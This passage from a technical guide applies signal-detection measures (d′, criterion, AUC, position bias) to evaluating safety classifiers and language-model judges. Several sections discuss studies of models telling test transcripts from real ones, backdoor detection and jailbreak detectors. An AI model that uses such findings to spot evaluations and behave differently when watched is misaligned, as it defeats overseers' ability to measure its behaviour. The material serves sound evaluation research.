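Allowing for unequal spread mattered. The averages for old and new words were 1.08 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread of the new words, and treating that as an ordinary d′ would have predicted 78% accuracy. The prediction that allowed for unequal spread was less exact for individual students, but it still explained 72% of the variation in their d′ on pairs.

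In an earlier memory study, Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002) concluded that the traditional signal-detection model distorted estimates of accuracy when applied to the two kinds of test. When they used models that treat memory as two separate processes, accuracy did not differ between the tests. Jang and colleagues object that this work mainly tested the equal-spread version of signal-detection theory. They also found that four different models, including the equal-spread one, predicted students' accuracy on pairs about equally well, so predicting accuracy correctly is weak evidence that a model is right.

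Results from vision research are less favourable. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed 17 experiments from three laboratories in which the two alternatives appeared one after the other. They also ran a new experiment comparing this task with two consecutive yes/no judgements with the same timing. They found little evidence that forced choice is free of bias or that it leaves sensitivity unchanged, and the new data did not support the √2 rule.

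The difference may come from the tasks. The words in the memory experiment were unrelated and appeared together on the screen, which suits the assumptions that the items are independent and that the observer compares them. An observer who watches two brief intervals has to remember the first while judging the second. Language models also read the items in sequence, although the first remains available to them. The human results therefore support the conversion under favourable conditions but don't show that it will work for a particular classifier.

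### A test on language models

Cacioli (March 2026) compared the two kinds of estimate in three language models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. The tests covered factual knowledge rather than safety.

In the rating task, the models wrote answers to 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word), for a total of 168,000 trials. Each answer's score was the average log probability that the model gave to its words, and sensitivity was how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones. In the forced-choice task, each model chose among four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, for a total of 6,000 trials. The three wrong answers came from the same subject area as the right one and were similar in length.

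The forced-choice d′ was higher than d_a by an average of 1.9 units across subject areas, although Cacioli had predicted before collecting the data that the two estimates would agree. Within each model, subject areas with a higher d_a also tended to have a higher forced-choice d′. The correlations were 0.84, 0.82 and 0.46, but none was significant with only five subject areas.

The paper's formula for d_a has an error, noted in the previous section, so √2 × z(AUC) is a safer basis for comparison than the published values. The table uses the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1.0.

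| Model | AUC | Published d_a | √2 × z(AUC) | Forced-choice accuracy | Forced-choice d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.773 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 97.5% | 3.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.713 | 1.97 | 0.80 | 94.5% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.836 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 80.4% | 1.91 |

With the published d_a, the gaps are 1.9, 0.9 and 0.5. With the values derived from the AUC, they are 2.3, 2.1 and 0.5, so correcting for the formula makes the disagreement worse. The correction also weakens Cacioli's suggestion that instruction training mainly changes the criterion. Cacioli based this on the nearly equal published values for the two Llama models, but the models' AUCs differ noticeably, so sensitivity probably changed too.

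Cacioli attributes much of the disagreement to the ceiling, since two of the models got nearly every forced-choice question right. The ceiling helps explain the weak correlations, because small differences in accuracy near 100% become large differences in d′, but it doesn't explain the size of the gap well. With 2,000 questions, chance variation would move a d′ of 3.31 by only about 0.15 either way, and occasional lapses would lower it. However, converting an accuracy this close to 100% into d′ depends heavily on the far ends of the bell curves, and Cacioli found signs that the scores of the two instruction-trained models weren't bell-shaped.

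Differences between the tasks probably matter more. The rating task compared answers to different questions, some much harder than others, while the forced-choice task compared answers to the same question. The same problem arises with matched pairs, where whatever the alternatives share does not affect the comparison.

The wrong answers also came from different sources. In the rating task, they were the model's own mistakes, which it had generated because it assigned them high probability. Cacioli checked how much this matters by having the models score fixed answers. The scores mostly did not distinguish right answers from the model's own mistakes (d_a of about 0), but they did distinguish right answers from randomly chosen wrong ones (d_a between 1.7 and 3.4). The problem with the formula may affect these values too, but the difference between them is large.

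Marking errors affected only the rating task, because the right option in the forced-choice task was known in advance. A human check of 1,200 judgements found that the automatic marking missed 30.1% of matches, often because an answer was wordy or used a name that wasn't on the list. These correct answers were put in the "wrong" group, which would reduce the measured separation.

The rating estimate also depended on the temperature. Between the lowest and highest settings, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in every combination of model and question set, while the share of correct answers fell, from 59.2% to 33.6% for Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA. Temperature also changes which answers the model writes, although Cacioli had expected it to move only the criterion. Mistral's √2 × z(AUC) on TriviaQA was 0.43 at the lowest temperature and 1.02 at the highest, so the forced-choice result had no single rating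 value to match.

Cacioli recommends that future tests use harder wrong answers to bring forced-choice accuracy down to 70–85%, where estimates of d′ are most precise. That would remove the ceiling but not the other differences. A direct test of the conversion would have the models score the same four options one at a time and then choose among them.

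## When a language model compares the pair: position bias and other distortions

A side-by-side test removes the effect of a general tendency to flag, but it can introduce position bias. A steady position bias is easy to measure and remove if the tester runs every pair in both orders and keeps the results for each order separate.

### Correcting for position bias

Suppose a model has a true d′ of 1.5 and is asked which of two items is harmful. Without bias, it answers "first" whenever the first item has the higher score, and it gets 85.6% of pairs right in either order. If it leans towards "first" by 0.8 standard deviations of the score difference, it gets 96.9% right when the harmful item comes first, but only 60.3% when it comes second.

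Accuracy averaged over the two orders is 78.6%, which the usual conversion turns into a d′ of 1.12. The bias adds 11 points to accuracy in the favourable order and subtracts 25 in the other, so the average falls, and running both orders is not enough to recover the true value.

The correction uses the rate of answering "first" instead of the accuracy. If P₁ is that rate when the harmful item comes first, and P₂ is the rate when it comes second, then:

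d′ = (z(P₁) − z(P₂)) / √2

b = (z(P₁) + z(P₂)) / 2

Here b is the position bias. A positive value means a preference for the first item, and a negative value a preference for the second. For the model above:

1. With the harmful item first, "first" is the right answer, so P₁ = 0.969.
2. With the harmful item second, "first" is the wrong answer, so P₂ = 1 − 0.603 = 0.397.
3. z(P₁) = 1.87 and z(P₂) = −0.26.
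4. d′ = (1.87 + 0.26)/1.41 = 1.5.
5. b = (1.87 − 0.26)/2 = 0.8.

In Excel, the formula for d′ is (NORMSINV(P1)-NORMSINV(P2))/SQRT(2). A small bias hardly needs correcting, but a large one can hide much of a model's ability:

| Position bias | Accuracy, harmful item first | Accuracy, harmful item second | Average | d′ from the average | Corrected d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
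| 0.4 | 92.8% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 96.9% | 60.3% | 78.6% | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 1.2 | 98.8% | 44.5% | 71.6% | 0.81 | 1.50 |

Running only one order is much worse than running both. With a bias of 0.8, a tester who always put the harmful item first would get a d′ of 2.6, and one who always put it second would get 0.4. Shuffling the order gives roughly the same average as running both orders, and the correction still works if the tester has recorded each pair's order.

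Most prompts label the first item A and the second B, so the measured bias combines a preference for a position with a preference for a letter. The correction removes both, because an item's letter changes whenever its position does. To measure each preference, a tester has to vary the letters and the positions separately.

If the model's word probabilities are available, the tester can remove the bias from each pair by averaging the log odds that the harmful item is the right answer across the two orders. A lean towards "first" raises the log odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so it cancels. In the example, this brings accuracy back up to 85.6%.

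Both methods assume that the bias is equally strong for every pair. If it varies, the variation acts like noise, and averaging over orders cannot remove it from the formula's result. If the bias had a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, the corrected d′ in the example would be 1.34 instead of 1.5. If a model always answers "first", P₁ and P₂ both equal 1, and its answers contain no information about its sensitivity.

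### Ties and inconsistent answers

Many testers deal with position bias by counting only consistent answers. Some treat a pair as correct only if the model picks the right item in both orders, so a changed answer counts as an error. Others exclude the pairs on which the model changes its answer and calculate accuracy on the rest.

Suppose that the model in the example gives each item the same score in both orders. It then picks the harmful item twice in 60.3% of pairs, picks the harmless one twice in 3.1%, and answers "first" both times in the remaining 36.6%. The rules give very different results:

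| Rule | Accuracy | d′ from the usual conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two orders | 78.6% | 1.12 |
| Count inconsistent pairs as wrong | 60.3% | 0.37 |
| Leave inconsistent pairs out | 95.0% | 2.33 |
| Use the correction | – | 1.50 |

Counting inconsistent pairs as wrong also lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%, because the model must choose correctly in both orders. A model that always answers "first" scores 0%. Leaving inconsistent pairs out makes the model look better because the pairs that remain are the easy ones.

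The way a tester counts ties also affects the measured d′. A model with a true d′ of 1.5 and no position bias might call a tie whenever the two scores differ by less than half the standard deviation of that difference. It would then get 71% of pairs right and 6% wrong, and call the other 23% ties. Its measured d′ would be 2.0 if the tester leaves the ties out, 1.3 if each counts as half a correct answer, and 0.8 if each counts as wrong. In a safety test exactly one item in each pair is harmful, so "tie" is never the right answer and the instructions shouldn't offer it.

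### Position bias in people

People show several kinds of bias in forced-choice tests, according to studies cited in *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*. In *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Temporal Discrimination*, most people who compared two durations favored one of the two answers. This bias grew with the difference between the durations, so it wasn't just a habit people fell back on when they had to guess.

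Bias can also shift from trial to trial. Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, asked 30 people which of two identical tones was higher or louder, and chose the "correct" answer at random. On average, people favoured neither the first tone nor the second. But they tended to repeat an answer after hearing that it was right and to switch after hearing that it was wrong. The previous trial significantly predicted the next answer for 19 of the 30, although it explained only 3.3% of the variation on average.

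This kind of bias cancels out over the whole test, so b stays close to zero and the correction doesn't remove the bias. The bias therefore lowers measured sensitivity. In a separate experiment on pitch, Jones and colleagues estimated that 13% of people's apparent improvement with practice came from a reduction in this bias. A language model that judges each pair in a fresh conversation has no previous trials to react to, which is a good reason not to put many pairs into one conversation.

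The scale and sign of b can differ between papers. Jones and colleagues multiply b by √2 to express the bias in standard deviations of a single item's score, and their negative values mean a preference for the first interval. On their scale, the model in the example would have a bias of −1.1.

### Position bias in language-model judges

Most of the evidence on language models comes from judges that compare the quality of two answers. Quality is partly a matter of taste, whereas each pair in a safety test contains a known harmful item, so these effects may differ in size in safety tests.

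In September 2026, Anand (*Ask Which, Not How Good*) had four judges compare each of 12 language models with a fixed baseline, gpt-4o-mini, on the same 24 prompts and in both orders. Overall, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but the advantage varied a good deal between models and reached 25 points for one.

Between evenly matched answers, an 8.6-point advantage corresponds to a b of only about 0.11. If a safety test had a bias of that size and a true d′ of 1.5, the average over both orders would convert to a d′ of 1.49, so the correction would make almost no difference. A test that used only one order would give 1.65 or 1.35, depending on the order. The 8.6-point position effect is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the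 order of presentation, although not all the audited papers used pairs.

Anand also found that comparing pairs was considerably more reliable than scoring on a rubric. Reliability here means the share of the variation in models' average results that reflects real differences between the models rather than one judge's leaning towards particular ones. With a single judge and unlimited prompts, reliability could reach 0.986 for pairs, but only 0.600 to 0.798 for rubric scores. More prompts can't raise these ceilings, because a judge that leans towards one model does so on every prompt.

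The true gap is probably smaller. Most of the rubric figures came from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With six current judges, the ceilings for rubric scores were between 0.798 and 0.929. The pairwise figure comes from only 11 models, and when Anand left out the 2023 models, which were easy to tell from the rest, the uncertainty range for pairs started at 0.824. Pairs still seem more reliable, but current judges may do nearly as well with a good rubric and well-chosen prompts.

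### Irrelevant features

Reliable judges can still be wrong in the same way. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a change of tone could alter a verdict. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its content, and asked again. The rewritten answer now won about 35% of side-by-side comparisons. When the judges scored each answer alone, the order of the scores flipped in only about 9% of cases.

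Position bias can't explain the difference, because the researchers ran both orders and combined the word probabilities. A more mundane explanation is that single scores were too coarse to show an effect. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of pairs that were equally good by design, but called only 2 to 7% of those pairs ties when they saw the answers together. When most answers get the same score, their order will rarely reverse, whatever the tester changes.

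A second experiment counts against that explanation. Tripathi and colleagues compared answers that followed every formatting instruction with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Two large judges could usually identify the better answer, whether they compared the pair directly or scored each answer separately. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in direct comparisons, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy from separate scores barely changed, so those scores did reflect quality and were less affected by assertiveness.

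The researchers also found that a judge's preferences can be circular. In 7.6% of the cases they checked with one Llama 3 judge and 10.8% with another, the judge preferred the first answer to the second and the second to the third, but didn't prefer the first to the third. A judge that gave each answer a fixed score and picked the higher one could not do this. The conversion from paired accuracy to d′ assumes a judge of that kind, so when preferences are circular, the converted value may not describe how the judge would treat single items.

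For a safety test, the obvious distractors are length, alarming words and an official or hostile tone. Running each pair in both orders doesn't remove their effect, because the longer item is still longer when it comes second. A tester can balance them, for example by making the harmful item longer in half of the pairs, and then compare accuracy between the two halves.

### Unstable winners

Language model judges don't always give the same answer to the same question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and for 28% of the questions, more than 20% did. The same judges also scored each answer alone, and the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10.

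Signal detection theory largely predicts that judges will pick winners their own scores hardly support, though Yagubyan treats this as a paradox. When two answers have almost the same score, small random variations will sway a judge that has to choose. Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of good answers from similar models, so the two answers were often about equally good. In a safety test, the same instability would count as errors and lower d′.

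Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which repeating a single prompt would not have revealed.

The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer, labelled A, on 21 of the 29 questions. This is weak evidence of position bias because GPT-4o-mini itself had written all the A answers and GPT-4o had written the others. As Yagubyan acknowledges, the judge may have been favouring its own style.

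### Choosing the best of several replies

The coarseness of single scores can matter more than any of these biases. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored replies from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt, it gave both replies the same score 59.8% of the time. Choosing by single scores achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 61.2% for side-by-side comparison.

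The judge evidently detected differences that its scores didn't reflect. When it gave two replies the same score but one was better, it almost always picked a winner once it saw them together, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The 61.2% figure is somewhat flattering because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad reply that was easy to spot.

The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four replies per prompt, in which the judge compared every reply with every other:

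| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from single scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

These samples are small, and pairwise comparison did better in a larger analysis with incomplete sets of comparisons (51.3% against 20.7%). Comparison seems to help when ties are the main problem, but it isn't a dependable way to pick the best of several replies. For both judges, the six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the four scores.

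### The realism win rate

The closest parallel in AI safety is the detection of tests by the models being tested. Developers run simulated scenarios to see whether a model will cheat or resist being shut down, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers therefore want to know how easily a model can tell test transcripts from real ones, which is a detection problem where the "signal" is that a transcript comes from a test.

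*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, measures realism by comparing pairs of transcripts. A judge, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranks one test transcript and one real transcript by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell them apart, and 0% that it always can.

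The test transcripts came from Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and the computer environment for another. In 50 tests of whether a coding agent would tamper with an impossible software test, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The judge is right whenever the test transcript loses, so these rates correspond to accuracies of 95.4% and 67.2%, or d′ values of about 2.4 and 0.6. The conversion is rough because it averages over all 50 tests and ignores any position bias.

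Kissane and colleagues also had the judge rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Both methods showed the same improvement, but they preferred the win rate, which they found smoother and more reliable. The ratings clustered around a few values, and the judge sometimes confidently rated real transcripts as tests.

Neither complaint proves that the judge is worse at rating single transcripts than at comparing pairs. A win rate averages 25 or more comparisons per transcript, so it would be smoother than a single rating even if the judge were equally good at both tasks. It would be fairer to compare the win rate with the average of many ratings of the same transcript. If the judge rates real transcripts as tests but gives test transcripts even lower ratings, the threshold is wrong and the AUC is unaffected. The judge lacks sensitivity only if the ratings of real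 and test transcripts overlap.

When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with other real ones, the judge regularly ranked conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding work. A low win rate can therefore reflect an alarming scenario rather than a poor simulation. In a scenario about shutdown, using real prompts and tools left the win rate near zero, while rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%. Pairing equally alarming transcripts would separate the two causes, but real transcripts of AI systems facing shutdown are hard to find.

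The researchers considered hiding one test transcript among many real ones, but decided against it partly because of the cost. The judge could also pick the odd one out by features such as length, without assessing which transcript was a test.

### Why pairs and ratings disagreed

In a later post on the forum LessWrong, Menon tested the same judges with both methods. The post used ten Petri transcripts, five about shutdown and five about tampering with a monitoring system, and ten real conversations about technical work. For each scenario, a judge compared every test transcript with every real one three times in each order, for a total of 300 comparisons.

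| Judge | Rise in win rate when the test transcript came second | Win rate, averaged over both orders | Win rate predicted from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 to 43 points | 28% to 45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 to 9 points | 4.4% to 7% | 0% |

The judges tended to label the first transcript as the test. Sonnet wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described it as genuine research when it came second. The sample answer in the prompt ranked the first transcript as more realistic, so a judge that copied it would have shown the opposite bias.

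The result in the last column is more surprising. When the judges rated transcripts one at a time, no test transcript had a higher average rating than any real one. A judge that used the same evidence on pairs would have picked out the test nearly every time, but Sonnet did so in only 55 to 72% of comparisons.

Position bias explains little of this. Even if Sonnet's lowest win rate (28%) and largest position effect (43 points) occurred together, correcting for the bias would raise its d′ only from 0.8 to about 1.1, still far too low for such a clean separation.

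Averaging explains more, at least for Opus. Menon averaged three ratings of each transcript before comparing the averages, but counted each direct comparison separately. If each comparison had an independent 7% chance of being wrong, a majority vote over three would be wrong about 1% of the time, which is close to the prediction from the ratings. For Sonnet, a majority vote over three would lower a 28% win rate only to about 19%.

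Different wording is also an unlikely cause, since Menon rewrote the question about pairs to match the question about single transcripts. So Sonnet may have used its evidence less well when it had two transcripts to read. The test transcripts were up to 75,000 characters long, and the judges could use up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning. Surface features may also have contributed. Menon had instructed Petri to add typos, casual language and routine system warnings to make its transcripts look real, and a judge comparing two transcripts may give such details too much weight, as the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study did with tone. Menon's experiment can't separate these explanations.

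The perfect separation rests on only ten real conversations, which were shorter than the test transcripts, so the ratings may partly reflect length or format. Sonnet had the same clues when it compared pairs, though, and it did worse there.

Menon leaves open which method comes closer to the awareness that researchers worry about. The single-transcript question is more realistic in that a model under test sees only its own situation, with no real transcript to compare it with. But the question must also be asked about real transcripts to reveal false alarms.

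### Two methods that agreed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also asked both kinds of question in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The institute showed Claude models two transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Separately, it loaded one transcript into a model's context and asked whether the interaction so far had been a test.

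Paired and single-transcript tests gave similar results on ordinary coding tasks, which the researchers took from their own staff's use of Claude Code and re-ran in a simulated environment. Most models did slightly worse than chance when they saw a simulated and a real transcript together, and the best was right 62% of the time. When asked about one transcript at a time, they called the simulated and real ones tests at similar rates. Models could recognise the test under both methods when the scenario gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were so high.

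Pair and single-transcript tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement on ordinary tasks is useful. Randomising the order of each pair stops position bias from favouring either kind of transcript, but the bias still pulls accuracy towards 50%, so a poor result on pairs could have concealed real ability. Single-transcript questions are free of position bias, and they led to the same conclusion. The bias also has a limited effect. Without it, 62% correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.4, and even a bias as strong as 0.8 would raise that estimate only to about 0.6.

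The methods differed more in how they ranked the models. In the pairwise test, Souly and colleagues found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the simulated coding tasks, and that both were better than Opus 4.1 at recognising the sabotage scenarios. Accuracy on single transcripts was about the same for all three. Pairs may be better at revealing small differences between models. But accuracy on single transcripts mixes sensitivity with bias, so a fair comparison would need d′ from both tests.

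## What a change of data does to the criterion and to accuracy

A classifier that did well in testing may do badly on new data. Four kinds of change can cause this:

- All the scores move up or down together, while the threshold stays where it was.
- The harmful and harmless scores move closer to each other.
- The base rate changes.
- A new prompt makes a language-model judge flag more or less readily.

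Sensitivity falls only when the two sets of scores move closer together. Shifting all the scores by the same amount changes the criterion, as does a new prompt. A new base rate leaves d′ and c the same but changes precision and usually accuracy. A tester can correct the criterion by moving the threshold, but restoring lost sensitivity requires a better classifier.

### When all the scores move together

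Suppose a classifier's scores average 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. Then d′ is 2 and c is 0. Now suppose the new data consists of prompts full of technical vocabulary, which raises every score by 0.8.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.841 | 0.964 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.159 | 0.421 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
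| c | 0 | −0.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.841 | 0.772 |
| Accuracy on matched or random pairs | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Accuracy at a 1% base rate | 0.841 | 0.583 |
| Precision at a 1% base rate | 5.1% | 2.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, so it equals ordinary accuracy when half the items are harmful. It fell by seven points, although the classifier separates the items as well as before. The threshold is still 1, but the midpoint between the average scores of the harmful and harmless items has risen from 1 to 1.8. This changes c, which is the threshold's distance from that midpoint. A forced-choice test can't detect this criterion drift, because both scores in each pair rise by 0.8 and the difference between them stays the same.

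If the scores had fallen by 0.8 instead, balanced accuracy would again be 0.772. But at a 1% base rate, ordinary accuracy would rise from 84% to 96%, because nearly all the traffic is harmless and the classifier would flag little of it. A team that watched only accuracy would think the filter had improved, even though its hit rate had dropped from 84% to 58%.

If d′ fell from 2 to 1.5 with the threshold still at the midpoint, balanced accuracy would be 0.773, almost the same as after the drift, but accuracy on random pairs would fall to 0.856. A change of base rate leaves the original classifier's accuracy at 84.1%, because its two error rates are equal, but changes its precision, which is 84.1% when half the items are harmful and 5.1% when 1% are.

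A new prompt can move the judge's own criterion, as the system prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study did. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* offers another way to see this, by plotting how often a model answers "yes" against a score for the strength of the evidence. The slope of the curve corresponds to d′, and the point where the curve crosses from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" corresponds to c. A prompt that changes only the criterion shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope.

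### The best criterion for the new conditions

The best criterion may be different for the new data, so restoring the old one isn't always right. In Landy's formula, the best c is ln(β)/d′, where β is the number of harmless items per harmful one, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss. At that point the harmful curve is β times as high as the harmless one, so flagging an item and passing it have the same expected loss.

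If the base rate is 1% and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, β is 99/20, or 4.95. For a d′ of 2, the best c is then ln(4.95)/2, or 0.8. The table shows the total error three criteria would produce on 10,000 items, counting each miss as 20 false alarms.

| c | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 | 356 | about 1,200 |
| 0 | 16 | 1,571 | about 1,900 |
| −0.8 | 4 | 4,165 | about 4,200 |

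The original threshold (c = 0) was already too low for this traffic, and the drift more than doubled the filter's cost. Undoing only the drift would leave that cost about 60% higher than necessary.

The best criterion also depends on how common harmful items are, even if the scores stay the same. If the share of harmful items rose from 1% to 10%, the best c would fall from 0.8 to −0.4. If d′ fell from 2 to 1 at the 1% base rate, the best c would rise to 1.6, where the classifier catches only 14% of harmful items. When harm is rare, a weak classifier does the least damage by this measure if it hardly ever flags anything.

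### Pooling data from several sources

Test sets often combine several sources, and scores may run higher in one than in another. Suppose that a classifier has a d′ of 2 on each of two sources, but all the scores from source B are 1 point higher than those from source A. Each source supplies equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Pairing every harmful item with every harmless one then gives four equally common combinations:

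| Harmful item from | Harmless item from | Distance between averages | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 0.921 |
| B | B | 2 | 0.921 |
| B | A | 3 | 0.983 |
| A | B | 1 | 0.760 |

The average, 0.897, is the pooled AUC. It converts to a d′ of about 1.78, although the true value is 2 on both sources, because pairs with a harmful item from A and a harmless one from B lose more accuracy than the opposite pairs gain. Drawing both items in each pair from the same source avoids this problem and gives an AUC of 0.921.

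The lower figure reflects a real problem for a filter that uses one threshold for both sources, as in the earlier example of weapons, drugs and fraud. At a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two midpoints, c is +0.5 on source A, where the filter misses too much, and −0.5 on source B, where it flags too much. The within-source figure shows what separate thresholds could achieve.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports such an offset in practice. Its detector looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained a language model to show only in response to a trigger. It uses a common method of speeding up text generation, in which a small model drafts words and a large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the large model usually rejects far more of the draft.

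The normal acceptance rate depends on the task. It averaged about 0.83 on mathematics problems and 0.68 on news summaries, so a threshold set on mathematics would raise many false alarms on summaries. The AUC for four tasks pooled was 0.969, but within single tasks it ranged from 0.874, on summaries, to 1.000. On chat, mathematics and code it was at least 0.965, which fits Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the signal survives a change of task and only the threshold needs adjusting. On summaries, some sensitivity was lost as well, since the normal scores were more spread out and closer to the triggered ones.

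Pooling can also overstate how well a classifier detects harm. If source A held only harmless items and source B only harmful ones, the distance between the averages would be 3 instead of 2, and the AUC would be 0.983, because the difference between the sources would add to the difference between harmless and harmful items.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found signs of this in probes that detect malicious prompts. Of the 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. When prompts from every dataset appeared in both training and testing, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the pooled AUC was 0.912. On the equal-spread scale, d′ fell from about 3.8 to 1.9.

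The probes probably relied on clues about where a prompt came from, since another classifier could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But the AUC of 0.912 may overstate the loss. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and any offsets between them would lower the AUC in the same way as the offset between A and B. Computing the AUC within each dataset would show whether this happened, but that is impossible for the eleven datasets with only one kind of prompt.

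A quick check for offsets is to find the threshold each source needs to produce the same false-alarm rate. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on language-model security, does this with a target rate of 1% and reports how widely the thresholds vary. If they vary widely, a single threshold will work poorly for some sources.

### Splitting a loss between drift and sensitivity

A tester with labelled items from the old and the new data can work out how much of a fall in accuracy comes from criterion drift:

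1. Apply the old threshold to both sets and calculate d′, c and balanced accuracy for each. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of a different base rate.
2. Use harmless items from the new data to reset the threshold, so that the false-alarm rate returns to its old value.
3. Calculate balanced accuracy on the new data again, using harmless items that played no part in setting the threshold.
4. Credit the accuracy regained to criterion drift, and the rest of the loss to lower sensitivity.

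The table applies this to the classifier from the first example, whose balanced accuracy was 84.1% on the old data.

| Change in the new data | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.80 | 77.2% | 84.1% |
| Harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.25 | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.8, harmful ones by 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.55 | 74.1% | 76.6% |

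Resetting the threshold recovers all the lost accuracy in the first row and none of it in the second. In the third row, accuracy fell by 10 points. Resetting the threshold recovers the 2.5 points lost to drift, but not the 7.5 lost to reduced sensitivity.

The second row also shows why c alone is not enough. The harmless scores and the threshold did not change, but c rose by 0.25 because the midpoint moved when the harmful scores fell. *FearCaut-Qwen* therefore counts a change as a pure criterion shift only if c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. Fixed limits like these are simple to apply, but in a small test chance alone can easily move either measure by more than that. If the spread of the scores also changes, d_a or the AUC should replace d′.

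Balanced accuracy is a poor measure for a filter with a very strict threshold, because it can rise when the threshold drifts towards the midpoint between the two classes' scores. The tester should instead reset the threshold so that the false-alarm rate on the new data matches the rate on the old data, and then compare hit rates. If the hit rate is still lower on the new data, the filter has lost sensitivity.

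Tests on constructed scores support the method. According to Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Varshney found that refitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift, but less than half of that lost to a weaker signal.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of fake-news classifiers, makes a similar split on real data. When the test articles covered topics absent from training, matching the old base rate recovered most of the lost F1, and a poorly placed threshold explained part of the remainder. The audit treats the fall in average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9475 as the true loss of discrimination. Average precision needs no threshold, but it depends on the base rate, so the AUC would have been a safer measure.

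### Curated prompts and real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of applying a threshold set on curated prompts to prompts from real users. The study used four detectors that read a language model's internal signals and a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is. It tested each detector on four language models, against twelve families of attacks meant to get round safety training.

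The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts that people had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these user prompts, depending on the language model. Other detectors had the same problem. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% when they used thresholds set on Dolly.

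Chance doesn't explain these rates. A threshold based on only 200 prompts could miss its target, but by the researchers' calculation it should rarely produce a rate above about 9%. Real-user samples of the same size also gave MTK better thresholds. A more likely cause is that MTK's reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, so it scores other Dolly prompts as especially harmless.

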